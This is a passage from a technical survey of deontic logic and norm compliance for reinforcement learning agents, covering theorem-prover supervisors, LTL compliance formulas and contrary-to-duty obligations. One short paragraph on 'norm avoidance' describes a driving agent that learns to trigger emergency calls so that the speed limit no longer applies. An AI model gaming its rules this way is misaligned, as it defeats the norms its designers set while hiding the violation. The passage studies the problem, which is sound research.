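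Neufeld and colleagues later separated the two questions in this dispute. They distinguish building an LTL operator that behaves like "obligatory", which they prove impossible, from writing formulas that describe the traces without violations. In DeoTEL, Soldà and colleagues define a permission as explicit evidence against a prohibition. A permission to park then guarantees that parking is not prohibited, whether or not anyone parks, so collecting information illegally wouldn't create a permission to collect it.

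A theorem prover can do the prior reasoning instead of a person. Neufeld and colleagues give an algorithm that checks every combination of atomic propositions, using a prover for defeasible deontic logic to find those where an obligation is unfulfilled. It then produces an LTL formula that excludes these combinations. If the law changes, the designer can edit the norms and run the algorithm again. The prover still has to work out what is obligatory before the agent has a formula to follow.

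## Agents that consult a deontic theorem prover, 2021 to 2026

An agent can also consult a theorem prover while it acts, without a formula prepared in advance. In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues built a supervisor around SPINdle, a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic. The supervisor runs as a separate program alongside an agent that has already learned its task. It restricts the agent's choice of actions but does not change its Q-values, so a designer can change the norms without retraining the agent.

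### Filtering actions in Pac-Man

Neufeld and colleagues tested the supervisor on Pac-Man, an arcade game in which the player moves through a maze, eats food pellets and avoids ghosts. Winning earns 500 points and each pellet earns 10. Eating a power pellet makes the ghosts "scared", and Pac-Man can then eat them for 200 points each. In the "vegan" version, a norm forbids eating ghosts, so obeying it means forgoing those points.

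The norm is about eating ghosts, but Pac-Man's only actions are to move in one of four directions or to stop. The supervisor therefore needs constitutive norms, which state that one thing counts as another. Moving north counts as eating a ghost if a scared ghost is within one cell of where Pac-Man would arrive. This rule is deliberately cautious, because the ghosts move at random and a nearby one may go elsewhere.

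At each step, the supervisor and the agent do the following:

1. The supervisor translates the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts into facts and adds the norms as rules. Together they form a defeasible theory.
2. SPINdle derives which actions are obligatory and which are forbidden.
3. The supervisor removes the forbidden actions. If one action is obligatory, it keeps only that one.
4. The agent takes the remaining action with the highest Q-value.

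If every action is forbidden, the supervisor scores each one to find the least bad. To score "north", for example, it adds O(north) to the theory as a fact. A norm that forbids going north then counts as defeated, and a norm that requires it counts as applied. The score is the number of applied norms minus the number of defeated ones, and the agent chooses among the actions with the highest score.

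Suppose two scared ghosts trap Pac-Man between them. Any action may count as eating one, so Pac-Man uses its Q-values to choose which ghost to eat, and the supervisor reports the violation. This is a deadlock but not a contrary-to-duty case, because there is no norm for what Pac-Man should do if it can't avoid eating a ghost. None of the Pac-Man tests included such a norm.

The merchant's two norms include a contrary-to-duty obligation. When bandits attack the merchant in a dangerous area, it can unload its goods, fight or try to escape. SPINdle derives both O(¬d), the obligation not to be in danger, and O(u), the obligation to unload. The supervisor uses only conclusions about available actions, so it ignores O(¬d). It keeps unloading as an option because unloading is obligatory, and removes the other two actions because a further rule lets the agent do only one thing at a time. The merchant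 then unloads, as it did in a later test of the supervisor.

Neufeld and colleagues ran 100 Pac-Man games for each set of norms, using an agent that had learned to hunt scared ghosts.

| Norms | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 1503.5 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Eat no ghosts | 92% | 1211.67 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Eat no blue ghosts | 94% | 1413.8 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
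| Eat no blue ghosts and avoid danger spots | 87% | 1336.2 | 0.00 | 0.88 |

With the supervisor, Pac-Man ate almost no forbidden ghosts. The danger spots in the last row are four places in the maze where the violation reports showed that Pac-Man might be unable to comply. Sometimes it ate a power pellet and a blue ghost in the same move, and the rule didn't apply because the ghost wasn't yet scared when Pac-Man chose the move. Adding a norm that steered Pac-Man away from these places reduced violations from 0.01 per game to zero, but 0.01 per game is only one ghost in 100 games, so the improvement could be due to chance.

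### The cost of not planning ahead

The supervisor runs the prover at every step. If no available action complies, it runs the prover once more for each of them. A single run is fast, since its time grows linearly with the size of the theory, but the time adds up over thousands of games.

A more serious drawback is that the agent plans as if there were no norms. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* gives the example of a self-driving car whose route crosses private land. The supervisor stops the car at the boundary, and the car has to turn back, although it could have taken a legal route from the start. If the road to the boundary is one-way, the car can't turn back legally.

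The same paper reports the effect in a small version of Pac-Man, with one ghost on a 5-by-3 grid. The supervisor stopped Pac-Man from eating the ghost but cut its win rate from 68.5% to 46.6% and its average score from 441.71 to 25.22.

Norm-guided reinforcement learning, which the paper introduced in 2022, uses the prover during training to avoid this. The agent learns a second Q-table for the norms alongside the one for its task. The reward for the norm table is

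R_N(s, a) = −1 if the prover derives O(¬a) in state s, and 0 otherwise.

The norm table therefore estimates how many forbidden actions lie ahead, with later ones counting for less. One version of the agent considers only the actions with the highest value in the norm table and picks the best of these for its task. Another adds the two tables after weighting the norm table. The two versions behaved identically in the small game.

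As long as every violation has the same penalty, a designer doesn't have to decide how large it should be. Changing it from −1 to −10 multiplies every value in the norm table by ten, so the same policies still do best on the norms.

After 9,000 training games, the agents played 1,000 test games with these results:

| Agent | Supervisor active | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
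| Ordinary Q-learning | No | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Ordinary Q-learning | Yes | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0.000 |
| Norm-guided | No | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Norm-guided | Yes | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

Training with the norms removed most violations and barely lowered the agent's score. Combining this training with the supervisor worked best, because the agent had learned to avoid violations and the supervisor caught most of its remaining mistakes. But giving the norms absolute priority backfired in a larger maze, where the agent estimated its Q-values from a few features of the game. The agent stayed at its starting position, where it couldn't violate anything.

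### Why repairs went unrewarded

Norm-guided learning failed on contrary-to-duty obligations. The 2022 paper explains this failure using its abstract pair of norms, which require an agent to do *a* or, failing that, *b*. An agent that doesn't do *a* should prefer *b* to *c*, a third action that no norm requires.

The prover's theory describes the state but not the action the agent is about to take. It therefore doesn't contain the fact that the agent is not doing a, which is needed to trigger the duty to do b. Adding the chosen action to the theory triggers this duty, but a strict rule then overrides the defeasible rule that requires b. Because the agent can do only one thing at a time, the strict rule makes an obligation to do a forbid both b and c. The agent therefore receives −1 whether it does b or c.

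The merchant had the same problem. Trained with norm-guided learning, it took the correct route, entering only the dangerous area it couldn't avoid. But when the bandits attacked, it fought, because fighting and unloading had the same value in the norm table and fighting let it keep its goods.

Neufeld revised the method in 2024 by changing what counts as a violation. The prover now receives the chosen action as a fact, and a violation is anything it can prove obligatory but can't prove true. The agent also records how many violations each action involves. It then chooses in three stages:

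1. It keeps the actions with the highest value in the norm table, which still gives −1 for any step with at least one violation.
2. Of these, it keeps the actions with the fewest violations at the present step.
3. Of these, it takes the one that is best for its task.

A merchant that fights in a dangerous area violates both norms, while one that unloads violates only the first. The two actions tie at stage 1, and unloading ranks higher at stage 2. In the experiment, the retrained merchant unloaded.

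The four traces show what the agent can now distinguish. The norm value in the table is the total norm reward for the trace, discounted by γ.

| Trace | Norm value | Violations at step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 0 |
| Repaired | −1 | 1 |
| Unrepaired | −1 | 2 |
| Repeated | −1 − γ | 1 |

This ranks the clean trace first, then the repaired, unrepaired and repeated ones. It separates the repaired trace from the repeated one, which a reparation chain could not do. The norms don't settle the order of the unrepaired and repeated traces, but the unrepaired one ranks higher because stage 1 counts steps with violations, however many violations each step contains.

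The contrary-to-duty obligation only breaks ties in this scheme. Fighting and unloading both end the attack, so they lead to equally good futures under the norms. If unloading took one step longer and kept the merchant in danger, the agent would choose to fight at stage 1 and the duty to unload would have no effect. Exact ties may also be rare when an agent must estimate its values from random events.

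Looking ahead can also lead the agent to violate a norm on purpose. On a map with four dangerous areas, the merchant could avoid the second area only by going through two others later. It entered the second area and unloaded there. This keeps the total number of bad steps low, but a designer who considers the prohibition absolute might object.

The revision also cut training time by an average of 99.54%. Before training, an algorithm runs the prover on every combination of an action and the basic statements that appear in the norms, and stores the number of violations for each combination in a table. Building this table took 484 milliseconds for the merchant. However, the number of combinations doubles with each additional statement, so the table may become too large for a long list of norms.

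The method still can't handle obligations that extend over time. It counts violations only within a single state and action, which is enough for the merchant example but not for the medicine cabinet example, where the order is due one step later.

Alcaraz's thesis builds on norm-guided learning with a pipeline called Pinocchio. Advisors representing different stakeholders argue about whether a norm applies in the current situation, and a learning agent trains on their judgement. Because writing the arguments by hand is laborious, Alcaraz also provides an algorithm for extracting them from data.

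For these agents, the problem most relevant to violated norms is what Alcaraz calls norm avoidance, in which an agent learns to game its norms. Suppose an emergency call lifts the speed limit for a driving agent. The agent could learn to trigger emergency calls whenever it is late. Because the exception defeats the norm, speeding would no longer be a violation, so a contrary-to-duty obligation attached to the speed limit would never come into force, and counting violations wouldn't reveal the problem.

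### A taxi that explains its violations

In *Normative Narrator*, Neufeld and van Berkel (2026) replace SPINdle with deolingo, a solver for answer-set programs that contain obligations and prohibitions. For each available action, the solver computes the facts and obligations that would hold if the agent took it. The narrator counts the violations and returns the actions with the fewest, so an action that repairs a violation ranks above one that doesn't.

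The test case is a taxi that carries passengers through a maze where a hurricane may develop. Its norms come in two pairs:

- With a passenger on board, the taxi must be at the destination. If it isn't there, it must head towards it.
- In an emergency, the taxi must be at a safe place. If it isn't there, it must head towards one.

An emergency also permits the taxi not to be at the destination. The second norm in each pair is a contrary-to-duty obligation, but an unusual one, because the taxi can't be at the destination when it picks someone up and so violates the primary obligation just by starting the trip. The number of violations therefore partly measures how long the trip takes. An achievement obligation with a deadline would describe the duty more naturally, since the taxi wouldn't violate it before the deadline.

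Neufeld and van Berkel trained a taxi for 2 million steps and ran 100 episodes with and without the narrator. The last four rows give the average number of violations per episode.

| Measure | Without narrator | With narrator |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers delivered | 98% | 55% |
| Not at a safe place in an emergency | 10.01 | 7.98 |
| Not heading for safety | 6.97 | 0.00 |
| Not at the destination | 2.66 | 6.24 |
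| Not heading for the destination | 0.39 | 0.00 |

With the narrator, the taxi never violated either contrary-to-duty obligation. But it delivered far fewer passengers and violated the duty to be at the destination more than twice as often. According to Neufeld and van Berkel, the taxi sometimes waited so long in a safe place that the episode ended before it finished the trip. Like the original supervisor, the narrator compares actions one step at a time and doesn't minimize violations over the whole trip.

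During training, the narrator can also penalise any action that isn't among those with the fewest violations. A merchant under attack would then be penalised for fighting but not for unloading, which gives it the incentive that the 2022 method lacked. But a merchant that always unloads would receive no penalty for being in danger, because no action available at that point avoids the violation. To discourage it from entering a dangerous area, the narrator would need information that a particular move leads there, which designers can supply in a knowledge base.

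When several actions tie and each violates a norm, the narrator can compare the values behind the norms. In one example, a passenger asks to go east to a hotel during a hurricane, and the taxi drives west towards a shelter. Neufeld and van Berkel left out the emergency permission to create a conflict. Driving west involves three violations, because the taxi isn't at a safe place, isn't at the destination and isn't heading there. Driving east would also involve three, because the taxi would be heading for the destination but not for safety. The taxi goes west because its designers ranked safety above duty.

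When the passenger asks for an explanation, the narrator lists the relevant facts, the obligations that the taxi met or violated, and the rules behind them. For the drive west, it traces the duty to head for safety back to the failure to be in a safe place, and from there to the hurricane. Such an explanation identifies the violation that triggered a contrary-to-duty obligation, which the agent's Q-values alone wouldn't reveal.

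### Repair duties based on false alarms

The supervisor and the narrator take the facts about the environment as given, but Waldner and colleagues' robot arm has to infer them from camera images. A world model, a neural network trained to predict the effects of actions, estimates what will happen if the arm pushes the cube in a certain way. Another component reads the cube's predicted position from the model's output, and the legal rules apply to that position.

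The robot plans its pushes rather than learning them through reinforcement. It considers sequences of up to three pushes, carries out the first push of the best sequence and then plans again. This gives it some of the foresight that the original supervisor lacked. A law-abiding version discards any push that it predicts would put the cube in an illegal cell. When rule R10 requires the cube to leave the centre cell, the robot's goal becomes the nearest legal cell.

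To test repairs, Waldner and colleagues changed the law during the task. At the third step, the sign turned white, which ended any permission to be in the centre. A new rule also required the cube to return to its starting cell. The cube was in the centre then in 152 of 400 runs, and in 112 of these it had been there legally until the sign changed. The robot moved the cube to a legal cell by the next step in 114 of the 152 runs, or 75%.

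In the main experiment, without the new rule, the law-abiding robot kept the cube out of illegal cells for the whole run in 64.7% of cases, almost six times the rate of a robot that ignored the law. A run counts as a failure if the cube enters the centre at all, even if it leaves at once.

Legal reasoning took 16.6 milliseconds per decision, compared with 12.5 seconds of planning for each push, so the prover added little to the running time. Perception was a much bigger problem. When the robot received the cube's true position from the simulator, its compliance rate rose to 93%. Without the true position, adding a safety margin of 4 centimetres around the cube raised the rate from 64.7% to 88.7%.

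Perception errors also created duties to repair violations that had never happened. The law-abiding robot concluded 129 times that the cube had to leave the centre, but in 68 of these cases the cube wasn't there. Although the robot reasoned correctly from the rules each time, in those 68 cases it changed its goal because of a false fact.

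## What one temporal formula can say about a violated norm, 2022

Running a theorem prover at every step takes time, and the original supervisor can't look beyond the next action. LTL tools avoid both problems by doing most of the computation before the agent acts and taking later steps into account. In safe reinforcement learning, engineers translate a requirement such as G ¬d into an automaton and train an agent to satisfy the requirement with the highest possible probability. They can also build a shield, a program that estimates how likely each action is to lead to a breach and blocks the risky ones.

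In 2022 Neufeld and colleagues asked how far these tools could enforce norms. The answer depends on what counts as representing a norm in LTL, and they distinguished two possibilities:

- **Explicit representation:** an LTL operator that means "obligatory", as O does in deontic logic.
- **Implicit representation:** an LTL formula that is true of exactly the traces that don't violate the norm.

Governatori tried to represent norms explicitly by translating "A is forbidden" as G ¬A. Alechina and colleagues replied with formulas that represent norms implicitly. Neufeld and colleagues proved that explicit representation is impossible. Implicit representation works for many norms but has problems with contrary-to-duty obligations.

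### An LTL operator for "obligatory"

In the proof, a trace complies with a norm if it never violates that norm. No trace can violate a permission such as "p is not obligatory when q is true", so every trace complies with it.

Let Ob(p, q) be the LTL formula that is supposed to represent O(p | q). Neufeld and colleagues require two things of it:

- **Meaning:** Ob(p, q) means "p is obligatory when q is true", so its negation means "p is not obligatory when q is true".
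- **Matching:** a trace satisfies Ob(p, q) exactly when it complies with O(p | q).

Their Theorem 1 states that no LTL formula meets both requirements, as long as there is some obligation that some trace complies with. The proof is short:

1. Take a trace that complies with O(p | q). By the matching requirement, it satisfies Ob(p, q).
2. By the meaning requirement, ¬Ob(p, q) expresses a permission.
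3. Every trace complies with a permission, so this one does.
4. The trace therefore satisfies ¬Ob(p, q).
5. The trace satisfies both a formula and its negation, which is impossible.

The matching requirement equates compliance with truth only for obligations, but step 4 also equates them for the denial of an obligation. Someone could reject this extension because a person can comply with a permission without having it. For example, a driver who stays off a private road complies with "you may use this road" whether or not anyone has given permission.

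The conclusion holds without the extension. By the matching requirement, Ob(p, q) must be true of the same traces as G(q → p), so its negation must be true of the same traces as F(q ∧ ¬p), which means that q is true and p is false at some step. But an agent can be free to leave p undone and still do p every time. On such a trace, "p is not obligatory" is true and F(q ∧ ¬p) is false, so the negation doesn't have the required meaning.

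The theorem therefore rules out a single formula that both states a duty and is true only when the agent fulfils it. The proof uses no temporal operators, only the principle that a formula and its negation are never both true, so the limitation is not specific to LTL. The same principle holds in standard deontic logic, which avoids the contradiction because O p can be true while p is false, so it does not meet the matching requirement.

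Neufeld and colleagues give up the meaning requirement and keep the matching requirement, because learning tools need a formula that is true of the right traces. A designer could do the reverse and add an atom for "p is obligatory", or a violation atom such as v₁ in the merchant example. The theorem doesn't exclude these atoms, because an atom for "p is obligatory" can be true whether or not the agent does p, and v₁ records a violation instead of stating a duty. The designer still has to define each atom and decide what follows from it.

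Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, cite the 2022 result for the claim that no LTL formula faithfully models an obligation. They then use LTL to express the conditions under which an agent violates a norm, an approach inspired by Anderson. The two positions are compatible if a faithful model has to meet both requirements.

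### Formulas for the compliant traces

Neufeld and colleagues call an implicit representation a compliance specification. The compliance specification for O(p | q) is G(q → p). The designer joins the formulas for several norms with ∧ if the norms have no exceptions.

Exceptions and priorities both have to be written into the conditions of norms. Governatori's final formulas for the Privacy Act did this for exceptions. For priorities, if O(p | q) takes priority over a conflicting norm O(¬p | r), the weaker norm becomes O(¬p | r ∧ ¬q). Neufeld (2023), in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, calls this tedious but not impossible.

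Some norms have no compliance specification because LTL can't describe every set of traces. For example, no LTL formula is true of exactly the traces where p holds at every second step and may or may not hold in between. A rule to take a tablet every other day, with no restriction on the other days, has this form. LTL can express the rule if the environment supplies an atom that marks the days when the tablet is due.

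### Full and weak compliance

When there is a contrary-to-duty obligation, "compliant" can mean either fully or weakly compliant. Neufeld and colleagues define a trace as weakly compliant if, for every obligation O(p | q) it violates, there is an obligation O(r | q ∧ ¬p) that it complies with. A trace with no violations is therefore both fully and weakly compliant. Alechina and colleagues' formula for weak compliance differs slightly because it requires at least one violation.

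Suppose a set of norms contains a primary obligation O(p | q) and a contrary-to-duty obligation O(r | q ∧ ¬p), and no other norm conflicts with them. Proposition 1 states that deleting the contrary-to-duty obligation doesn't change which traces are fully compliant:

1. A trace that complies with every norm also complies with every norm that remains after the deletion.
2. Conversely, suppose a trace complies with all the remaining norms. These include the primary obligation, so there is no step where q is true and p is false.
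3. The contrary-to-duty obligation applies only at such steps. It therefore never comes into force, and the trace can't violate it.

For the gentle murder puzzle, this means that someone who never murders has no use for a rule about how to do it.

Proposition 2 is the counterpart for weak compliance. With some exceptions, deleting the *primary* obligation doesn't change which traces are weakly compliant. With only the two norms, the proof runs as follows:

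1. Suppose a trace is weakly compliant with both norms. No further norm could repair a violation of the contrary-to-duty obligation, so the trace must comply with it. The trace is therefore still compliant after the deletion.
2. Conversely, suppose a trace complies with the contrary-to-duty obligation, and restore the primary obligation. If the trace violates the primary obligation, it has already complied with the duty that repairs this violation. It is weakly compliant in either case.

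Neufeld and colleagues exclude norms that conflict with either obligation and norms that apply only because the primary obligation is in force. A library's duty to send reminders to anyone who is obliged to return a book is an example of the second kind, because deleting the duty to return the book would also end the duty to send reminders.

They also exclude cases where the contrary-to-duty obligation has a repair of its own. For example, under the library's chain of duties to return the book, pay the fine or surrender the card, a borrower who is late, doesn't pay and surrenders the card is not weakly compliant, because paying the fine is the only repair for being late. Without the duty to return books on time, the same borrower would be weakly compliant, because surrendering the card would repair the only violation, the unpaid fine. The definition is therefore stricter than the reparation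 chain for the same rules, which classifies this borrower's conduct as sub-ideal, just like paying the fine.

The 2022 statement needs another exception, for a primary obligation that also repairs the violation of another norm. In the library example, the duty to pay the fine is the primary obligation for surrendering the card, but it also repairs lateness. If the library deletes this duty, a late borrower who pays is no longer weakly compliant, because no remaining duty repairs the lateness. Neufeld's dissertation restates the proposition for primary obligations that don't interact with other norms, which would exclude this case if "interact" is read broadly.

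### One dividing line for four traces

The merchant's two norms meet all these conditions. The specification for full compliance is G ¬d ∧ G(d → u), which by Proposition 1 is equivalent to G ¬d. The specification for weak compliance is G(d → u).

| Trace | Full compliance: G ¬d ∧ G(d → u) | Weak compliance: G(d → u) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | True | True |
| Repaired | False | True |
| Unrepaired | False | False |
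| Repeated | False | True |

The specification for full compliance gives a merchant no reason to unload once it is in danger, because the formula is already false and unloading can't make it true. The specification for weak compliance is satisfied if the merchant unloads every time it is in danger, so the merchant has no reason to avoid danger.

A different formula could divide the traces differently. For example, G(d → u) ∧ G(d → ¬X F d) requires the merchant to unload when in danger and never to be in danger again. It is true of the clean and repaired traces and false of the other two, so it separates the repaired trace from the repeated one but no longer from the clean one.

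Every formula divides traces into those that satisfy it and those that violate it, so no single formula, however complicated, can sort traces into the three or more ranks that the merchant's norms require.

Using probabilities doesn't remove this limit. Before it enters danger, an agent trained on G ¬d may prefer a policy that satisfies the formula with probability 0.9 to one that does so with probability 0.5. Once it is in danger, the probability is zero whatever it does next, so the formula can't guide it when the contrary-to-duty obligation is supposed to.

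The limit applies to a single formula, not to LTL as a whole. Alechina and colleagues used three formulas to separate full compliance, weak compliance and violation under the Privacy Act. An agent could also use several formulas if something outside LTL ranked them. In 2026 Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler cited the 2022 paper in criticising a deep reinforcement learning method that trains an agent on a single LTL specification. They argued that such a method can't handle conflicts between norms or contrary-to-duty obligations.

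For compensatory obligations, the specification for weak compliance may be good enough. Neufeld points out that the agent may in theory violate the primary obligation any number of times if it always makes amends. But a single formula fails for obligations like the gentle murder rule, where the agent should violate the primary obligation only when it has no choice.

### Compiling norms into forbidden states

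Neufeld and colleagues used SPINdle, the supervisor's theorem prover, to generate compliance specifications automatically. Their algorithm goes through every combination of true and false atoms. It gives the prover each combination along with the norms, and the prover derives what is obligatory. If something is obligatory but the prover can't show that it is true, the combination is forbidden. The resulting LTL formula requires that no forbidden combination ever occurs.

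Neufeld's dissertation illustrates this with a rule that people must save electricity when a room is empty. Under a second rule, having the lights off counts as saving electricity. Two atoms give four combinations to check.

| Room | Lights | Is saving obligatory? | Can the prover show saving? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupied | Off | No | Yes | Allowed |
| Empty | Off | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
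| Occupied | On | No | No | Allowed |
| Empty | On | Yes | No | Forbidden |

The compliance specification, G ¬(on ∧ empty), omits the reason for the rule, which is to save electricity. Neufeld counts this as a loss of transparency, since someone who reads only the formula can't tell which norm it serves.

Neufeld and colleagues prove that the formula is true of exactly the compliant traces, but the formula they print needs a small correction because it lists only the true atoms in each forbidden combination. Suppose collecting information (A) is forbidden without a court order (C), so the forbidden combination has A true and C false. The printed version would give G ¬A, which also excludes collecting information with a court order. The proof works if the formula lists the false atoms as well, which gives G ¬(A ∧ ¬C) in this example.

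The main computational burden is the number of prover runs, which doubles with every additional atom. The merchant game has 29 atoms, including ones for whether bandits are attacking, what the merchant is carrying, and what is in its own cell and the four neighbouring ones. These make more than 500 million combinations. Neufeld suggests using only the atoms that matter for the norms. The merchant's rules about danger need only three, one for being in a dangerous area and one each for carrying wood and ore, which make eight combinations. The algorithm runs only once, before training.

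### Actions described by their effects

The algorithm has more trouble with actions. In this version of the model, labels describe only states, so a formula can't refer directly to stopping or unloading. A driver at a red light must stop, but the state doesn't show whether the driver is stopping, so the algorithm would forbid being at a red light at all. It would also fail to enforce a ban on drinking while driving, because the state doesn't show what the driver is about to do.

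A second algorithm runs the prover again for each combination of atoms and each action. An action becomes mandatory in a forbidden combination if it makes that combination compliant, and prohibited in an otherwise allowed combination if it causes a violation. To express the result in LTL, the designer describes each action by the states before and after it. Unloading, for example, becomes "the merchant has goods now and has none at the next step".

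Such a description can fit the wrong events. In one of Neufeld's examples, an oncoming car swerves into a driver's lane, and the driver is obliged to sound the horn. Suppose the designer describes sounding the horn as "the other car is swerving now and is not swerving at the next step". The driver then appears to have violated the norm if the horn has no effect, and appears to have complied by doing nothing if the other car corrects its course. For a description to be reliable, Neufeld requires that no two actions share it and that it fit every possible result of the action.

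Neufeld and colleagues tested the method on an "environmentally friendly" merchant. Picking up wood counts as deforestation, which is forbidden, but the merchant may pick up wood if it has none. The resulting formula forbids a merchant that already has wood from moving from "wood in this cell" to "resources collected from this cell". The best route under this formula matches the one the supervisor produces, and the merchant reaches the market with exactly one piece of wood. It still cuts down other trees on the way, because doing so earns a small reward and the norms don't yet forbid it.

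In a stricter version, cutting down a tree also counts as deforestation, and permission to pick up wood implies permission to cut. One permission depends on another, as in the Privacy Act. The algorithm handles this correctly because the prover works out the permissions before any LTL formula exists. But the description of cutting as "at a tree now, at wood at the next step" is too broad. If wood were already lying in the cell next to a tree, a merchant that had wood and walked from the tree to that cell would appear to have cut down the tree.

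### The pacifist merchant

Neufeld and colleagues designed the merchant game to test such difficulties. The merchant may not return to the cell it has just left, so it can't retreat from an attack the way it came. The version they used is deterministic, and attempts to escape from bandits always fail. After about 8,000 training games without norms, the merchant gathered as much as it could along the way and fought the bandits.

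The map has two dangerous areas. The merchant can't get to the market without entering the first, but it can avoid the second by taking a less rewarding route. A merchant that follows both pacifist norms as closely as possible collects ore, unloads it in the first area, takes the safe route around the second and gathers wood on the way to the market. The first area therefore tests the contrary-to-duty obligation, and the second tests whether the primary obligation still has any effect after a violation.

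| Method | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|
| Full compliance specification | The merchant can't leave the area around its home |
| Weak compliance specification | The best route goes through both dangerous areas |
| Supervisor | The merchant unloads in the first area and avoids the second |

With both norms, the algorithm forbids all four combinations that include danger. Unloading satisfies the second norm but leaves the merchant in danger, which is still a violation. The algorithm records only whether a violation occurs. The formula is equivalent to G ¬d, and the merchant can satisfy it only by staying near home.

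Neufeld and colleagues obtained a specification for weak compliance by applying Proposition 2 and deleting the primary obligation. The new formula requires the merchant to go from having goods to having none whenever it is in danger. It doesn't discourage the merchant from entering a dangerous area, so the merchant takes the more rewarding route. As a side effect, the formula forbids the merchant to enter a dangerous area without goods, because it can't then go from having some to having none. Neither norm requires the merchant to carry goods there.

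The supervisor does better because it compares the available actions at each step, so an earlier violation doesn't make the later choices equivalent. Its success also depends on the map. The merchant can still avoid the second area when it gets there, so the supervisor doesn't have to plan ahead.

Neufeld and colleagues chose the routes for the two specifications by hand, taking the best of those that satisfied each formula, because the shielding tool they wanted to use was still under development. Only the supervisor's route came from running a trained agent. Since the game involves no chance, choosing by hand is enough to show which behaviour each formula allows, and the two failures follow from the formulas themselves. But choosing by hand doesn't show how easily an agent would learn the routes, or how a shield would behave if every available action violated the formula.

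Neufeld and colleagues suggested two approaches. One was to use linear dynamic logic, which is more expressive than LTL and which they expected to suit weak compliance. But its formulas are also either true or false of a trace, so a single formula would still give only two ranks. Their other suggestion was to train an agent with several objectives, so that it pursues full compliance when it can and weak compliance when full compliance is unlikely.

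On the merchant's map, falling back on weak compliance would not be enough. Every route to the market enters the first dangerous area, so G ¬d is false of all of them. If the merchant unloads each time, G(d → u) is true of both the route with one dangerous area and the route with two. The agent would again choose between them by reward alone and enter the second area. A formula that allows danger only once would distinguish the two routes, but a map with two unavoidable areas would need a formula that allows it twice. The designer needs a method that counts violations to avoid writing a new formula for each map.

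## Checking what a learned policy ought to do after a violation, 2022 to 2025

A reward function assigns a number to every trace, so unlike a single formula, it can sort traces into as many ranks as a designer needs. In 2022, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas used this ranking to define obligation in *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems*. In their logic, Expected Act Utilitarianism (EAU), an agent ought to bring about whatever its best available action guarantees, where the best action is the one with the highest expected reward. Despite its name, the logic doesn't assume that utilitarian ethics is correct.

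Rong and Ding's temporal deontic logic takes the acceptable histories as given. EAU computes them from the reward, so an agent can have obligations that nobody wrote down. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas want designers to be able to find these obligations. For example, the designer of a nurse robot may expect that it ought to help a patient, but be surprised that it also ought to speed away afterwards with a probability of at least 0.4.

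### From rewards to obligations

In EAU's branching histories, each moment is a visit to a state of the decision process, and each action leaves some histories open and rules out the rest. What the agent ought to do at a moment follows in four steps:

1. The value of a history is the discounted sum of its rewards.
2. The quality of an action is the value to expect if the agent takes it and acts as well as possible afterwards. Q-learning estimates the same quantity.
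3. The optimal actions are those with the highest quality.
4. Ought(A) is true if every optimal action guarantees A, which means that A is true on every history the action leaves open.

*A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020), which used an earlier logic of this kind without probabilities, states explicitly that whether an action is optimal depends only on its value, not on which obligations the resulting histories satisfy.

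Few outcomes are certain in a random environment, so A is usually a statement about probability. EAU takes these statements from probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which puts probability bounds on formulas built with operators such as F and G. For instance, P≥0.9[F goal] means the agent eventually reaches the goal with probability at least 0.9.

In one of Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's examples, an agent chooses between two actions, K1 and K2:

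- K2 leads to a history worth 10 or to one worth 5, with equal probability. B is true on both. The quality of K2 is 7.5.
- K1 leads to a second choice. There, K3 yields a history worth 7, on which A is true. K4 yields 8 with probability 0.7 and 4 with probability 0.3, which averages 6.8, and A is false either way. An agent acting as well as possible would choose K3, so the quality of K1 is 7.

K2 is optimal and guarantees B, so Ought(B) is true.

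If K3 yields 10 instead of 7, K1 becomes optimal, and an agent that keeps acting optimally will take K3 and make A true. But Ought(A) is still false, because K1 alone leaves K4 open. The 2022 operator depends only on what the present action guarantees, whatever the agent does later. This doesn't suit reinforcement learning, where an agent normally follows a whole policy.

*Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) therefore adds a strategic operator, under which Ought(A) is true if A is true on every history that can result from following an optimal policy. In the modified example, the optimal policy takes K1 and then K3, so the agent ought to bring about A. From here on, "Ought" has this strategic meaning.

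EAU can express an obligation together with its violation. Ought(A) ∧ ¬A is true when the optimal policy guarantees A but the agent departs from that policy and A turns out false. An LTL formula that is true only of compliant traces can't express this combination. The 2022 paper includes the principle that "ought" implies "can", but words it as "if the agent ought to ensure A, then it ensures A", which seems to exclude violations. The accompanying proof shows only the intended principle, that some available action ensures A.

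### Checking obligations automatically

*Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* uses an algorithm to test whether an agent has a given obligation. The algorithm computes the optimal policy, deletes every action that the policy doesn't choose, and passes what remains to Storm, a model checker for probabilistic systems. If the formula is true there, the agent has the obligation.

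The algorithm assumes a single optimal policy and breaks ties if there are more, but the definition requires every optimal policy to guarantee A. If fighting and unloading were equally good for a merchant under attack, neither would be obligatory, but the checker could report that one of them was. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas mention that the algorithm could check all optimal policies instead.

They tested its speed on a model of a cart balancing a pole, with 50,000 states and more than 3 million transitions. Checking each of the seven obligations whose times they list took 21 to 25 seconds on a laptop processor. Checking whether the agent had any policy that would ensure the same formulas took 47 to 63 seconds.

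A designer still has to think of the formulas to check, and there can be more than 100,000 short ones alone. The 2022 paper offers a tool that proposes true obligations and learns from the designer's ratings which kinds are interesting. In a pilot study with only four graduate students, the tool's final proposals received an average rating of 66 out of 100, compared with 13 for randomly chosen obligations. The test environment, a grid with a cliff, had no ethical content.

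### Testing a contrary-to-duty obligation

The 2024 paper's example of the medicine cabinet, where A is a full cabinet and B is an order at the next step, has the general form

Ought(A) ∧ ¬A → Ought(B).

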